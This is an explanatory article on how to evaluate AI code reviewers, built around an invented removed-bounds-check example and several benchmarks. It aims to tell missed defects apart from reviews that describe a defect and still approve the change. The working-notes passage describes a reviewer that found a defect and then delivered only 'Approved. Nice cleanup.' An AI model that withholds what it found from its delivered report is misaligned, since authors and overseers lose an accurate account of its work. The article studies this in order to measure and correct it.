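# AI reviewers that document a defect and still approve the change: telling this failure apart from missed defects

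## What an AI reviewer delivers, and two ways its approval can be wrong

An AI code reviewer is a language model, or a group of them, that reads a proposed software change, writes down the problems it detects and, in many set-ups, approves or blocks the change. Sometimes it approves a change that contains a serious fault. It may have missed the fault, or it may have described the fault in its written review and approved the change anyway. The decision alone does not show which of these happened, but the difference matters for the repair because a more thorough search may not help a reviewer that had already found the fault.

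### Pull requests and reviews

In a book chapter on its own practice, Google defines code review as a process in which someone other than the author reviews code, often before it enters the shared codebase. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, through the patches that open-source developers posted to mailing lists, to the web-based tools of the 2000s.

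Today most of this work happens in pull requests. A *pull request* is a set of code changes that the author submits for review before it is merged into a project. Its central part is the diff, which lists the lines that the change removes and adds. The code-hosting site GitHub launched the format in 2008, and according to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the original merge button stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved.

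A reviewer writes comments, often on particular lines, and then decides on the change as a whole. GitHub's documentation lists three options: "Approve" means the change is ready to merge, "Request changes" means the author should address the feedback first, and "Comment" leaves feedback without a decision. A *finding* is a specific problem that a reviewer reports, whatever the verdict. The *verdict* is the reviewer's decision on the change: approve, block, or comment without deciding.

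### What an AI reviewer reads and returns

AI reviewers use the same format. CodeRabbit, a dedicated review product, comments on individual lines much as a colleague would, and coding assistants such as GitHub's Copilot now review code as well as write it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 GitHub pull requests with an AI author and at least one AI reviewer. These made up under a tenth of the AI-written pull requests they could identify, but their quarterly number grew more than a hundredfold between the first and third quarters of 2025.

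AI review products differ in what they give the model to read. The
diff is the minimum, but it may not show whether a deleted line mattered. Anthropic's *Code Review* therefore runs several agents over the diff and the surrounding code, then checks each candidate problem against the code's behaviour before posting it. Copilot also reads instruction files in a team's repository, according to GitHub. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave their reviewer the text of the issue (the report of the bug or missing feature behind the change) and a copy of the project with the change applied. The reviewer could open any file, run commands and write its own tests. It could not see the official fix or the tests that would settle whether the change was correct.

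The reviewer returns findings, usually with a label on each. Copilot marks every comment High, Medium or Low. Anthropic uses Important for a bug the author should fix before merging, Nit for a minor issue, and Pre-existing for a bug that was already in the code. CodeRabbit's headers (potential issue, refactor suggestion, nitpick) sort comments by kind, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb do not treat them as a severity scale.

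Many reviewers also give a verdict on the whole change. The format of a review doesn't force this verdict to agree with the labels on individual findings, so a review can report a serious defect and still approve the change. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark of merge decisions for libraries of formal mathematics, leaves less room for such disagreement by defining its labels in terms of the merge decision. The reviewing system rates each aspect of a change as good, concern, blocker or unknown, and a "concern" may merit a reviewer's attention but is not by itself a reason to refuse the merge.

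A wrong approval from an AI reviewer can do more harm if it counts towards the approvals that a repository's administrators require before a change can merge. Copilot's approval does not count by default. Copilot leaves a "Comment" review with an assessment of whether the change looks ready, and a person decides. GitHub used to present this as a principle, saying that developers would always decide whether to merge. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval satisfy the requirement, across an organisation or only for chosen file paths, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes. The web-hosting company Vercel had already gone further in its largest repository. Its *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an agent that classifies each change by risk and approves the low-risk ones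 without a human reviewer.

If an AI reviewer only comments, as Anthropic's does, a person still has to decide on the change, and a clear description of a defect can alert that person to the problem even when the reviewer's overall assessment is favourable. But when the reviewer's approval counts towards merging, the change may merge before anyone has read the description.

### When approving with comments is right

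It is often correct to approve a change while criticizing it. Google's engineers approve a change by marking it "LGTM", for "looks good to me", and Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* recommends doing so in certain situations even when the reviewer's own comments are unresolved, partly so that an author in another time zone does not lose a day waiting. Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests labeling comments with prefixes such as "Nit", "Optional" and "FYI", because authors may otherwise take every comment as an order. Both practices reflect Google's guidance that reviewers should approve a change that improves the codebase, even if it isn't perfect.

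Whether an approval with comments is proper or mistaken depends on the *blocking policy*, the rule that says which findings must stop a change and which may be noted and passed. Some companies state this policy explicitly. At the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, engineering standards contain SHOULD and MUST statements, and each standard is either "approved" or "enforced". A finding under an approved standard is only a recommendation. Once the standard is enforced, the AI reviewer responds to a breach of a MUST by withholding approval or blocking the change, depending on severity. The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, about 7%. It would be wrong to count all the others as faults mistakenly let through.

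Policies also differ, and the same finding can call for opposite verdicts under two of them, so an approval can be called wrong only once we know which policy applied. Under the prompt that Shen and colleagues used, a change fails only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters; remarks on style, security, performance and complexity count as feedback. A sample policy from Anthropic for a backend service puts leaked data in the top category, along with incorrect logic. A reviewer that notices personal data going into a log file and approves with a comment could well be following the first policy and violating the second.

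### A removed bounds check

A small invented case shows the two failures side by side. A weather service stores a hundred temperature readings in an array, and a short function returns the reading at position `i`. Before reading, the function checks that the position lies inside the array, which programmers call a bounds check. A pull request with the title "Simplify read_sample" deletes that line:

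```diff
 int read_sample(const int *samples, int count, int i) {
-    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return ERROR;
     return samples[i];
 }
```

The value of `i` comes from users' web requests, and no other code checks it. After the change, a request for reading number 5,000 makes the program read memory outside the array. The service may crash, or it may return an unrelated number as a temperature. Under the team's blocking policy, a change can't merge if a user's request can crash the service or produce wrong data, but reviewers may note problems with naming, style and leftover code and still approve the change. The right verdict is therefore to block. The missing check is the *target defect*, meaning the known defect in a test case that the evaluator expects the reviewer to find.

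One AI reviewer returns this:

> Approved. Much easier to read. Nothing uses the parameter `count` any more, so you could drop it.

Another returns this:

> Approved. Without the range check, a request for a position past the end of the array will read memory outside it and could crash the service. You could validate `i` in a follow-up. Otherwise, this is a nice simplification.

The author learns from the review about `count` that one parameter is unnecessary. The comment is accurate and concerns the right function, but it does not indicate any danger, so the fault will stay hidden until a test, another reviewer or a crash exposes it. This is a *missed defect*, meaning that the reviewer approved a change it should have blocked and did not mention the target defect in its review.

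The review about the range check describes what triggers the fault, its consequence, and a remedy, which is all the author needs to fix it. But the review also approves the change, so the author can merge without applying the remedy. A careful author might fix the line first, but a hurried author or an automatic merge will not. This is a *documented approval*, in which the reviewer describes the target defect but approves a change it should have blocked.

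A score based only on verdicts would record a *false acceptance*, meaning any approval of a change that the reviewer should have blocked, both for the reviewer that missed the defect and for the one that described it. A score based only on comments would give full marks to the review that described the defect, without recording that the reviewer approved the change anyway. Approvals that document the defect are common enough to matter. In a November 2026 study of 810 reviews, Shen and colleagues report that 111 of the 290 approvals of faulty patches named the defect, according to the language models that coded the reviews.

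### The grid of outcomes

A review of a faulty change either describes the target defect or does not, and either blocks or approves the change, which makes four outcomes. A sound change, meaning one that the policy allows to merge, adds two more. The table's example of a sound change is a hypothetical version in which the author moved the bounds check into the calling code, so that no bad position could reach the function.

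| Change | Target defect in the review | Verdict | Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Described | Block | Correct block | Blocks because a bad position reads memory outside the array |
| Faulty | Described | Approve | Documented approval | Describes the same fault and approves |
| Faulty | Not described | Approve | Missed defect | Mentions only the unused parameter and approves |
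| Faulty | Not described | Block | Wrong-reason block | Blocks because the function's name is unclear |
| Sound | None present | Approve | Correct approval | Approves the version with the check in the calling code |
| Sound | None present | Block | False alarm | Blocks that version, claiming that nothing checks the position |

A *wrong-reason block* is a correct blocking verdict whose stated reason is not the target defect. It counts as a success if only verdicts are scored. In the example, the reviewer blocks the change over an unclear function name, so the developer may rename the function, resubmit, and get the faulty code approved in the next round. The reviewer has also misapplied the policy, which does not allow blocking over an unclear name, so its verdict was correct only by luck.

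A *false alarm* is a blocking verdict on a change that the reviewer should have approved. A test has to include sound changes to catch false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Reviews that comment without deciding don't fit in the grid. An evaluator can require a decision, as Shen and colleagues did with a strict pass or fail, or count the undecided reviews separately.

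Two rates distinguish missed defects from documented approvals. The *naming rate* is the share of faulty changes whose review describes the target defect, whatever the verdict. The *approval rate after naming* is the share of those reviews that approve the change. Suppose two reviewers, Ash and Birch, each review the same 100 faulty changes and approve 50, so they have the same false acceptance rate. Ash describes the defect in 40 reviews and blocks all 40 of those changes, along with 10 others for other reasons. Its naming rate is 40%, its approval rate after naming is zero, and all 50 of its false acceptances are missed defects. Birch describes the defect in 90 reviews but blocks only 40 of those changes, and it blocks the remaining 10 changes for other reasons. Its naming rate is 90%, its approval rate after naming is 50 out of 90, or about 56%, and all 50 of its false acceptances are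 documented approvals.

Birch goes wrong somewhere between the finding and the verdict, and an evaluator can test that step without any search for defects. In a *hand-over test*, the evaluator gives the reviewer a confirmed finding and the blocking policy and asks only for a verdict. For the weather service, the evaluator would supply the sentence about reading memory outside the array, state that the fault is real, and attach the team's rule about crashes and wrong data. If the reviewer still approves the change, it cannot be because it missed the defect.

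## Building test cases: which defect is present, and must it block the change?

To use the grid of outcomes, the evaluator must already know what is wrong with each change and what the reviewer should do about it. The first step of the procedure is therefore to build test cases. For each case, the evaluator must write down the target defect and whether the blocking policy requires a block before running any review. An evaluator who reads the reviews first may be tempted to accept a vague remark as a description of the defect, or to decide that a defect the reviewer let through was minor.

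### Writing down the defect

The description has to be specific enough that two graders would agree on whether a review contains it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, built MALPR-BENCH, a benchmark of security reviews. For each faulty change, they recorded the affected behaviour, the missing or violated condition, and the consequence. "Authorization issue" would be too vague, because it also fits neighbouring problems and doesn't identify what the maintainer needs to change. For the weather service, the description might read: "`read_sample` no longer rejects positions outside the array, so a user's request can crash the service or return a wrong temperature."

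Chen and colleagues also listed the alternative descriptions that graders should accept and the nearby problems that earn no credit. They froze each entry before grading began, and their rules require them to regrade every affected review if they later revise an entry.

The evaluator should also show that the defect is present. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how coding agents repair rule violations, the researchers wrote an automatic check for each defect before opening the pull request. They then confirmed that the check found the defect in the changed code but not in the original. The evaluator should also look for any other faults in the change, because a reviewer that rightly blocks the change over one of them will look as if it blocked for the wrong reason.

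### Where faulty changes come from

Undoing a real fix is a quick way to create a faulty change. Chen and colleagues took fixes from security advisories published in 2025 and reversed a protective check in each, which gave them 37 cases. The removed bounds check in the weather service is the same kind of case. The evaluator knows what the defect is and why it matters, but the deletion is visible in the diff, so the reviewer only has to ask why the line was removed. PRGuard, a reviewer that Chen and colleagues built and ran on two different models, identified the target defect in all 37 cases with each model. A naming rate from such cases will probably overstate how well a reviewer identifies defects in general.

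Leaving a fix incomplete hides the defect better. In seven other cases, Chen and colleagues kept most of a real fix but left out one of its checks. No changed line shows the fault, so the reviewer has to realize that a check is missing elsewhere. PRGuard identified the target in three of the seven with either model. However, few fixes can be used this way. A search of 3,688 advisories yielded 213 usable fixes for authorization flaws in web software, and only 11 of those had a part that the researchers could leave out.

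An evaluator can also write incomplete fixes by hand. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) describes 12 small Python programs with partial fixes that make the reviewer's own example work while other required checks still fail. Running the full set of checks on every revision shows whether the defect remains. But each program has only two files, so the reviewer has far less code to search than in a real project.

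An evaluator who plants a defect controls its type and location, and can plant it in private code whose fixes no model has seen. However, the planted change may do no harm. *BuggyMLE* (2026) injects bugs into machine-learning code and measures the effect of each one separately. Its records distinguish harmful changes from decoys with no effect and from changes that improve the result. Without such a check, an evaluator could count a correct approval as a missed defect.

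Coding agents supply a more natural kind of fault, in patches that look right and pass the available tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a patch solves each task. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened those tests by targeting code that the old ones didn't reach and by generating plausible but wrong patches to expose what the tests still let through. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. These patches resemble what a reviewer would meet in practice, and Shen and colleagues took their faulty patches from this source. However, nobody chose the defects in advance, so the evidence for each one is a failing test, which may require something that the task does not.

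Finally, an evaluator can trace a real bug back to the pull request that introduced it. This is usually done by running `git blame`, which shows the commit that last touched each line, on the lines that the fix changed. That commit may only have reorganized the code, so the link between bug and pull request can be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used a language model to screen 1,168 such links and kept 736. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, combines the surviving bugs with others that human reviewers had caught before merging. When they inspected 40 bugs from the final pipeline, 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

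The best reviewer in CRBugBench caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, but 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. A benchmark made solely of bugs that human reviewers noticed may therefore be too easy.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also traced bugs with `git blame`, starting from the SWE-bench tasks. It kept a bug only if the bug led back to a single pull request and a language model judged it detectable from the code. This left 174 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The filter removes unfair cases, but it may also remove defects that a human reviewer could have caught.

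### Planted defects in astrophysics code

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, built a benchmark for a pipeline in which AI agents write tools to analyse X-ray observations. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by a model from a different provider. Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and prepared 69 control changes with no planted defect. The defects include invented data, angles with the wrong sign, confusion of degrees with radians, and tests that cannot fail. Eleven are errors that the pipeline's own reviewer had objected to in earlier work, which shows that an AI reviewer can find them.

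The automatic checks stopped 18 defects, and 47 reached the review. Zhou tested eight models from five providers as the reviewer. They rejected between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects, and between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most of both. It let through one defect but rejected 58% of the controls.

GPT models made 113 false rejections, judging the tests inadequate each time, and Zhou found that most of their objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or code. The pipeline's reviewer is supposed to judge whether the tests are adequate, so some of these rejections may have been correct under its instructions. The benchmark's controls are changes in which Zhou planted no defect, but they may still fail the merge policy. The false-rejection range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each control meets that policy.

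Zhou also had a language model check the reasons the eight reviewers gave for rejecting the planted defects, and 295 of 308 rejections named the right defect. Each reviewer was tested on 47 defects, making 376 reviews in total, so 68 ended without a rejection. At most six of those 68 ended that way because the reviewing model returned no usable verdict. Zhou didn't check whether the other reviews described the defect, so the reviewers may have missed the defects, described them and still approved the changes, or done some of each.

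### Sound counterparts and fair rechecks

Without the controls, GPT-5.6 Sol would look almost perfect. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a case with the same problem. A small reviewer model, given a patch and a list of automatic warnings, correctly rejected the patch in all five votes. Under the same conditions, it also rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches, so the correct rejection is weak evidence of good judgement.

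The best control is a correct version of the faulty change that differs from it as little as possible. Chen and colleagues used the complete security fix as their control. If a reviewer blocks the faulty version and approves the complete one, it is probably responding to the defect. If it blocks both, it may tend to block any code that handles permissions. An unrelated clean change can't separate these explanations as well because it differs from the faulty one in many other ways.

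Counterparts also keep habitual warnings from inflating the naming rate. A reviewer that warns about array bounds whenever a function reads an array will appear to have found the missing check in the weather service. The habit becomes clear only when the reviewer gives the same warning about the counterpart, where the calling code contains the check.

Some labels will be wrong despite these precautions. Rechecking only the cases in which the reviewer disagrees with the label biases the result in the reviewer's favour. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 changes faulty, but 20 of them are sound. The reviewer approves 50 of the 100, including 10 of the sound ones. If the evaluator rechecks only the approvals and corrects those 10 labels, the false acceptance rate falls from 50% to 40 out of 90, or 44%. Rechecking all 100 labels would also find the 10 sound changes that the reviewer blocked. The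 false acceptance rate would then be 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the 10 blocked changes would count as false alarms.

In medical testing this practice is called discrepant analysis, and Alula Hadgu criticized it in 1999 as biased and unscientific. Shen and colleagues avoided it by checking all 90 of their labels against written rules, and they changed 11, some in each direction. The temptation is especially strong with documented approvals, because the review itself may contain an argument that the defect doesn't matter. An evaluator who finds that argument convincing should apply the same standard to the changes the reviewer blocked.

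### When a test demands more than the task

A strict test can create documented approvals that are not mistakes. Suppose the weather team asks for a function that returns an error when a position lies outside the array. The official fix does this and also writes "position out of range" to a log. Someone then strengthens the tests to require everything the official fix does, including the exact log message. A coding agent's patch returns the error but logs "bad index", so it fails the new test and enters the benchmark as faulty, with the log message as its target defect.

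A careful reviewer notes that the message differs from the wording elsewhere and approves the patch. The benchmark counts this as a documented approval. But the task never specified the message, and the team's policy lets reviewers pass a problem of this kind, so the reviewer acted correctly. If a less observant reviewer approved the patch without mentioning the message, the benchmark would count that as a missed defect, which is also unfair. Reviewers that read more closely will have more of these cases counted as documented approvals.

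Real benchmarks have this problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the official patch. They revised or removed those tests, and the revised set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The 53 tasks show how often a new test was at fault, but not how many of the 2,184 rejected patches were valid alternatives. Of the patches that Shen and colleagues used, 55 were labelled wrong. A language model compared the issue with the tested behaviour and flagged 32 of these as cases where the issue may not require that behaviour.

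### Must block, may pass, or policy silent

The remedy is to label each target defect against the blocking policy, whatever the tests report. Two labels are not enough, because a policy rarely covers everything. The weather team's policy gives these labels:

| Label | Example finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Must block | A position past the end of the array makes the program read other memory | The request can crash the service or return a wrong temperature |
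| May pass | Nothing uses the parameter `count` any more | The policy lets reviewers pass leftover code |
| Policy silent | The function now copies the whole array on every request, which doubles the response time | The policy has no rule about speed |

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow project rules, each automatic check first selects the work a rule applies to and then tests whether that work complies. A rule that doesn't apply gets a different result from one the agent broke. Test cases for reviewers need the same distinction, because approving a change despite a finding the policy doesn't cover doesn't violate the policy.

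Only the must-block cases belong in the count of missed defects and documented approvals. In a may-pass case, the ideal review describes the problem and approves the change, so these cases show whether a reviewer blocks too readily. The evaluator can leave out the policy-silent cases or ask the team to decide them. If the team adds a rule about speed, the reviewer must receive it too, or it will be graded on a rule it wasn't given.

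Past merge decisions are a poor substitute for these labels. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 pull requests written by AI agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, while 31.2% came from workflow factors and 33.1% had no visible rationale. Severity ratings are more informative, but they still need a rule for turning them into verdicts. Pereira and colleagues had a language model rate each defect low, medium or high, but those ratings don't determine whether a medium defect must block a merge.

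### What existing benchmarks record

Most review benchmarks score the reviewer's comments and don't require a verdict. On CR-Bench, built by Pereira and colleagues, the best systems described about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist described only 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. On CRBugBench, the best reviewer described 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. The two benchmarks tested different models on different bugs, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

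Other benchmarks take their answers from human reviewers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built MCR-Bench from 2,269 multi-round reviews. Each defect has a card with its description, location, severity and state in every round, such as "open" or "resolved". The author fixed each resolved defect, but the policy may not have required the fix. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures whether AI tools raise the same issues as human reviewers, and the tools found about 40% of them. Yang and colleagues object to using unfiltered human comments as a standard because people raise trivial points and overlook real problems. *Sphinx* (2026) does include clean changes, 50 for every 450 faulty ones, for which the correct response is "No comment".

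*RTLReviewBench* (2026) contains matched correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. It scores the verdict, then audits the explanation only if the reviewer correctly called a faulty design faulty. In the table, "partly" means the researchers checked the text of only some reviews.

| Benchmark or study | Source of the faulty code | Checks whether the review describes the defect | Scores a verdict |
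|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench, by Pereira and colleagues | Real bugs traced to their origin | Yes | No |
| CRBugBench, by Yang and colleagues | Real bugs found before or after merging | Yes | No |
| MCR-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues | Defects that human reviewers raised | Yes | No |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | Yes | No |
| *Sphinx* | Realistic faults, with some clean changes | Yes | No |
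| *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* | Patches by coding agents | No | Yes |
| *RTLReviewBench* | Faulty versions of hardware designs | Partly, for correct detections | Yes |
| Astrophysics code, by Zhou | Planted defects | Partly, for rejections | Yes |
| Django patches, by Shen and colleagues | Patches that fail stronger tests | Yes | Yes |
| MALPR-BENCH, by Chen and colleagues | Reversed and incomplete fixes, and real vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |

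As with the two reviews of the weather service, an evaluator needs the comments to tell a documented approval from a missed defect, and the verdict to tell it from a correct block. Both must come from the same review, because separate totals don't show how often the reviewer described a defect and still approved the change. Suppose a reviewer describes the defect in 60 of 100 faulty changes on one run and approves 50 of the same 100 on another. Even if it behaved identically on both runs, the number of documented approvals could be anywhere from 10 to 50.

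Checking only some of the review text leaves a similar gap. Zhou read the explanations for rejections and could separate correct blocks from those made for the wrong reason, but did not sort the approvals.

An evaluator can reuse cases from a comments-only benchmark such as CR-Bench, which supplies a known defect and its fix for each pull request. The evaluator would have to write a blocking policy, label whether each defect must block the change under that policy, and apply each fix to the original change to make a sound version. The reviewer would then receive the policy with each change and return a verdict as well as comments.

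## Sorting reviews by what they describe and what they decide

Once the target defects and policy labels are settled, the evaluator runs the reviewer on every case and places each review in the grid of outcomes. The verdict is usually easy to read because the reviewer returns it in a fixed format. Deciding whether the review describes the target defect is harder, since reviewers hedge, mention problems in passing and sometimes describe a fault only partly correctly. A rule that is too loose will count missed defects as documented approvals, and one that is too strict will do the reverse.

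### A rule for "described"

Chen and colleagues count a review as describing the target defect when it states all three parts of the defect's written description: the affected behaviour, the missing or violated condition, and the consequence. The earlier weather-service review that mentioned a position "past the end of the array" meets this standard because it names the missing range check, the read outside the array and the possible crash.

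*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 real changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A finding must explain what triggers the vulnerability, which operation becomes unsafe, and which security condition the code violates. The wording and cited lines may differ from the reference answer, and the reviewer doesn't have to demonstrate an attack.

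Neither rule requires the reviewer to show that the defect is real, and Chen and colleagues score the supporting evidence separately. A correct description is enough to distinguish a reviewer that documented the defect and still approved the change from one that missed it.

### Hard cases

Suppose that each of the following reviews approves the weather-service change. The first expresses a vague worry:

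> Approved. Might be worth double-checking the edge cases for `i`.

This is a missed defect because the author can't tell from the sentence what goes wrong or for which values, and it would fit almost any function that takes a position.

A comment can also sit on exactly the right line and still miss the point:

> Approved. With this line gone, nothing reads `count`, so the compiler may warn about an unused parameter.

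The comment is true, but an author who acted on it would remove the parameter and leave the fault in place, so this too is a missed defect. Graders who match findings by location would wrongly count it as a detection, as they would many similar cases. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues examined in SecPRBench, the reviewer had reported something in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. Yang and colleagues also ran the reviewers on repaired versions of the changes, where scoring by location would have credited about three quarters of the reviews with finding a vulnerability that was no longer there.

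Two cases from the data-transfer program curl show how the researchers decided whether to give credit. In one, a change left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. A reviewer noticed the pointer but concluded that it was a memory leak and a latent hazard. The researchers gave no credit, because the real danger was that the program would use the freed memory. In the other, a change stopped curl from clearing an old header value, so curl kept sending it. The reviewer called this a dangling pointer and cited a different function, but it did explain that the old value stayed in place and was used later. The researchers gave credit, since a review that misnames the type of error still earns it if the cause and effect are right.

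Some reviews describe the defect as intended behaviour:

> I approve this change. Reading a position past the end of the array now returns whatever memory follows it instead of an error. I assume that is deliberate, to save a comparison on every call.

This is a documented approval. The reviewer understood what the code now does and misjudged whether the team would accept it. Compare a reviewer that gets the facts wrong:

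> Approved. The range check was redundant, because the calling code already validates `i`.

Here the reviewer noticed the deletion but wrongly believed it was harmless. Under the grading notes of Chen and colleagues, a review that names the mechanism but denies its security impact earns credit for identification, but not for evidence. By that standard, both reviews are documented approvals. Marking the second one separately is still useful, because reading the calling code might have corrected that reviewer, while the reviewer that assumed a deliberate trade-off already had its facts right and would not have benefited from searching further.

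A severity label doesn't change whether the review describes the defect:

> Approved. Nit: a request for a position past the end of the array skips the old check and can crash the service.

This is also a documented approval. The label "nit" shows how important the reviewer thought the problem was, so it is part of the decision. The grader should record it in a separate column, since it may later help explain the verdict.

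Finally, the defect may appear in the reviewer's reasoning and then disappear. Suppose its working notes contain this:

> There is no range check now, so a large `i` reads outside the array and could crash the service. Fixing this is probably out of scope for a cleanup.

The author receives only the review "Approved. Nice cleanup." This counts as a missed defect in the grid, because nobody who receives the review learns of the danger. Chen and colleagues also score only the delivered review. But an evaluator who can see the reviewer's notes should flag the case, because the reviewer did find the defect.

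The same loss can happen in reviewers that first collect candidate findings and then filter them. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, describes a production tool whose filter deletes comments without keeping a list, count or log. From the outside, a finding the filter removes looks the same as one the reviewer never made. If the set-up allows it, the evaluator should save the candidates before the filter runs.

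### Grading the reviews

The evaluator should add rulings on these hard cases to the *rubric* (the written grading instructions) before freezing it. Allowing for acceptable alternatives in the rubric can also make grading more accurate. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) tested this on a related task, having a language model judge whether patches were valid. The model did better with rubrics that people had revised to allow alternative solutions than with unrevised rubrics or with the official patch alone.

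Graders should not know which system wrote a review. Chen and colleagues hid the system, its underlying model, its configuration and the overall results from graders. An evaluator can also remove the verdict before graders judge whether the review describes the defect. A grader who has read "Approved" may take a partly clear warning less seriously than one who has read "Blocked", which would bias the comparison the grid is for.

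At least two graders should then code each review independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of review comments, people and language models judged whether a review had identified each known issue, and kappa was between about 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of graders. Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 for the main grading model and 0.62 in a cross-check with a second model. Graders can therefore apply a rule of this kind fairly consistently, but they still disagree often enough to change a small count.

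An evaluator needs a way to settle those disagreements. When Zheng and colleagues built MCR-Bench, they discarded every task on which three runs of their annotation model differed. That is reasonable when choosing test cases, but an evaluator can't discard disputed reviews. Those are the hedged and half-right ones, and dropping them would make the two failures look easier to separate than they are. Chen and colleagues used two language models as graders, and two people jointly decided every case on which the models differed. Because they decided together, the study doesn't show how often they would have disagreed on their own.

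People should check some of the agreements as well, since two language models can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues compared two judge models on 2,143 SecPRBench reports, and the models agreed on 96.9% of them. They then checked 25 of the agreements and found all of them correct. They also checked 25 disagreements and found that their main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was right in 21. In the other four, it was too generous because it broadened part of the target's description, supplied a step the reviewer had left out, or combined partial findings about different mechanisms. A rubric can explicitly forbid each of these. Shen and colleagues' study of 810 reviews used two language models as coders and a third to settle disagreements, but had no human check.

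An evaluator can also test the graders. Kwon rebuilt a scoring procedure after discovering that hand scoring had counted claims in four empty answers. To test the new procedure, Kwon mixed 12 fabricated claims with 12 real ones. The procedure rejected all of the fabricated claims and none of the real ones. A larger set would be better, because a perfect result on 12 fabricated claims is still compatible with a true rejection rate of only about 75%. An evaluator of code reviews can easily run a similar test by adding a few empty reviews and some descriptions of defects that aren't in the code.

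### MALPR-BENCH

The reversed and incomplete fixes in the previous section came from MALPR-BENCH, a security benchmark of 89 "malicious" pull requests and 50 benign controls from 44 repositories and eight language families. A pull request counts as malicious if it carries a target vulnerability, whatever its author intended. Chen and colleagues used 14 of the 89 to develop PRGuard and held back the other 75. Those 75 are 19 incomplete fixes from project histories, the seven incomplete fixes (Pool A) and 37 reversed fixes (Pool B) from security advisories, and 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found in real projects. The researchers confirmed each of the 12 by carrying out a working attack.

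Each review of a malicious pull request gets three yes-or-no scores:

- **Verdict (V)** is 1 if the reviewer blocks the change.
- **Identification (I)** is 1 if the review describes the target vulnerability under the three-part rule.
- **Evidence (E)** is 1 if the review also supports that description with correct facts and locations in the code. A review can't earn E without I.

A block is *attributable* if all three scores are 1, which Chen and colleagues write as A = V ∧ I ∧ E. The first two scores are enough to place a review in the grid. A review with V = 1 and I = 0 is a wrong-reason block, and one with V = 0 and I = 0 is a missed defect if the reviewer approved the change. An attributable block is stricter than the grid's correct block because it also requires evidence.

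Chen and colleagues compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit on 31 cases, made up of the 19 incomplete fixes from project histories and the 12 new vulnerabilities. PRGuard ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek v4-pro. The researchers counted CodeRabbit as blocking a change whenever it rated an actionable security finding Critical or Major, so its verdicts are inferred from severity labels.

CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 changes and PRGuard blocked 22, so CodeRabbit would rank slightly higher on verdicts alone. But CodeRabbit identified only 16 of the targets, while PRGuard identified 22. CodeRabbit supported all 16 with evidence and blocked all 16 of those changes. PRGuard supported 20 of its 22 with evidence and had 19 attributable blocks.

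| Cases | Number | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| Unsafe behaviour present in the code | 17 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Required protection absent | 14 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Incomplete fixes from project histories | 19 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New vulnerabilities found by PRGuard | 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

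These totals place all of CodeRabbit's reviews in the grid: 16 correct blocks, eight wrong-reason blocks, and seven reviews that neither blocked the change nor described the target. It never described the target without blocking the change. PRGuard identified the target in 22 cases and blocked 22 changes, but these were not all the same cases. Its 20 supported identifications and 19 attributable blocks mean that in one case it identified the target, gave good evidence and still didn't block. To reach 22 blocks, it must also have blocked at least one change without identifying the target.

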